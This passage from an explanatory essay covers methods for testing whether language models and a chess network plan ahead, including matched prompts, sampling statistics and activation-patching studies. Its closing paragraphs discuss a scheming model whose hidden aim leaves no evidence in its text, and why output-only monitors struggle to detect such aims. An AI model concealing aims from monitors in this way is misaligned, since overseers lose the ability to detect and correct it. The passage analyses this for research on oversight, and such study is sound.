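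A model could pass this pair by associating "American" with "an", so the test also needs pairs that go the other way, such as "an estate car" in British English and "a station wagon" in American English. Across a balanced set, neither the dialect nor the description alone predicts the article. The model has to combine them, most obviously by finding the noun. It could have learned the article for some combinations directly, but this is less plausible for rarer objects. The questions that Maar and colleagues used for nouns such as "eye" and "heart" are less closely matched, because most of them differ in much more than one word.

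| Test | Result that favors planning | Rival it rules out | Rival it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest noun and article conflict | The article follows the likeliest noun | Adding up the probabilities of all the nouns | Probabilities that training has sharpened |
| Invented words | The article fits the new word | Memorized pairs of article and noun | Looking back at the word's first letter in the prompt |
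| Forced wrong article | The intended noun appears anyway | Choosing the noun to fit the article | Choosing the noun late, with little weight on agreement |
| Second line without the rhyme cue | The line still leads to the rhyme | Ignoring the rhyme until the last word | A subject or stock phrase that favors the rhyme |
| Matched prompts | The article changes with the later requirement | Associating the description with one article | A learned association for the whole combination |

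Each of these tests leaves different alternative explanations open, so passing several is much better evidence of planning than passing one a thousand times. It still isn't proof, since a model could use a different shortcut on each test.

### Lessons from the human experiments

In the dispute over "a" and "an" in human readers, Nieuwland and colleagues call for theories of prediction that specify how large an effect should be. A researcher testing a language model could apply this to the elevator example by ending the prompt with "is called the" and reading the probability of "elevator". If it is 90%, a model that bases its article fully on the noun should give "an" about 90% of the combined probability of "a" and "an". If changing "British" to "American" raised that share only from 5% to 10%, the effect would be statistically significant with enough prompts, but it would mean that the noun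 has little influence on the article.

Preregistration matters at least as much in tests of models as in tests of people, because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. Before running the test, the researcher should fix the prompts, the temperature and the way to count answers such as "an electric lift". Someone who tries 20 wordings and reports the one that worked has the same problem as someone who picks among 18 analyses of brain recordings.

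The prompts also need the treatment that readers and sentences should get in human experiments, as samples from a larger population. If a researcher uses $m$ prompts and draws $k$ answers from each, the standard error of the average success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the success rate between prompts and $\sigma_w$ is the typical standard deviation of single answers to the same prompt. Suppose the rate averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between prompts, which makes $\sigma_w^2$ equal to 0.16. Ten prompts with 1,000 answers each give a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Five hundred prompts with 20 answers each also take 10,000 answers, but the standard error is only 1.4 points. Even this is too optimistic if all 500 prompts come from one template, because they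 may succeed or fail together.

Finally, a failed test is weak evidence against planning unless the model can do everything else the test requires. Nieuwland and colleagues checked that their readers responded to unlikely nouns and noticed wrong articles. The equivalent checks for a model are whether it produces the right noun after "the" and whether it writes "an" when the prompt has already named the noun. The two smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an" in the tests by Hanna and Ameisen. Without the second check, we can't tell whether they failed to anticipate the noun or just never use "an" in such sentences.

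### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a useful comparison because researchers can know the best sequence of moves in advance. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, without the program's usual search through later positions. From a public collection of puzzles with one winning first move, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Like a good behavioral test, this filter removes cases where simpler methods give the same answer.

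Leela has a hidden state for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, chosen to affect Leela's move strongly and the weaker network's only slightly. They then patched hidden states from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, in a middle layer, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination. A probe could identify the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network. These results are strong evidence that Leela uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in puzzles selected to require it. They were weaker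 when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though probing was much less accurate at that distance. When two lines of play were about equally good, disturbing the later move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, so the network seems to consider both. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

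A behavioral test can miss look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different, often quieter, move. Signs of look-ahead were only somewhat weaker in these failed puzzles than in 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by similar criteria. When they steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. In a separate set, the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover answers that later layers had overridden.

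*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position where it could checkmate immediately, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defense. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead, just as a wrong article is weak evidence that a language model didn't represent the noun.

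### When only the output is available

Most people who want to know whether a commercial model plans can't examine its hidden states, but they can change its prompts and sample many answers. Some providers also show next-token probabilities or let users write the start of the model's reply. This access is enough for most of the tests above, though not for those that edit embeddings. The results can rule out particular explanations, such as a memorized article or a rhyme that has no effect until the end of the line. They can also show that a model doesn't keep a secret choice, as the branching games of hangman did. They can't rule out every explanation that doesn't involve planning, because some left-to-right generator that doesn't plan would produce the same text with the same probabilities.

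Monitoring is harder than testing, because a monitor usually has to work with whatever text the model writes. A scheming model might have a hidden aim that doesn't affect its text until a certain opportunity arises. Everything it writes before then is equally probable with or without the aim (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1), so we couldn't learn whether the aim exists by reading even a million pages. A monitor could still catch the harmful action itself, if it recognizes the action in time.

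If a model's aim affects the text that comes before it, as it does by definition in backward planning, that text contains evidence of the aim. But to detect it, a monitor would have to know how probable the text would have been without the aim. A developer who has found the model's representation of the aim can estimate this by removing the representation and having the model write the text again. Outsiders can only change the prompt and compare the results. This works for a rhyme or a noun that the prompt calls for, but may not work for an aim that the model acquired in training.
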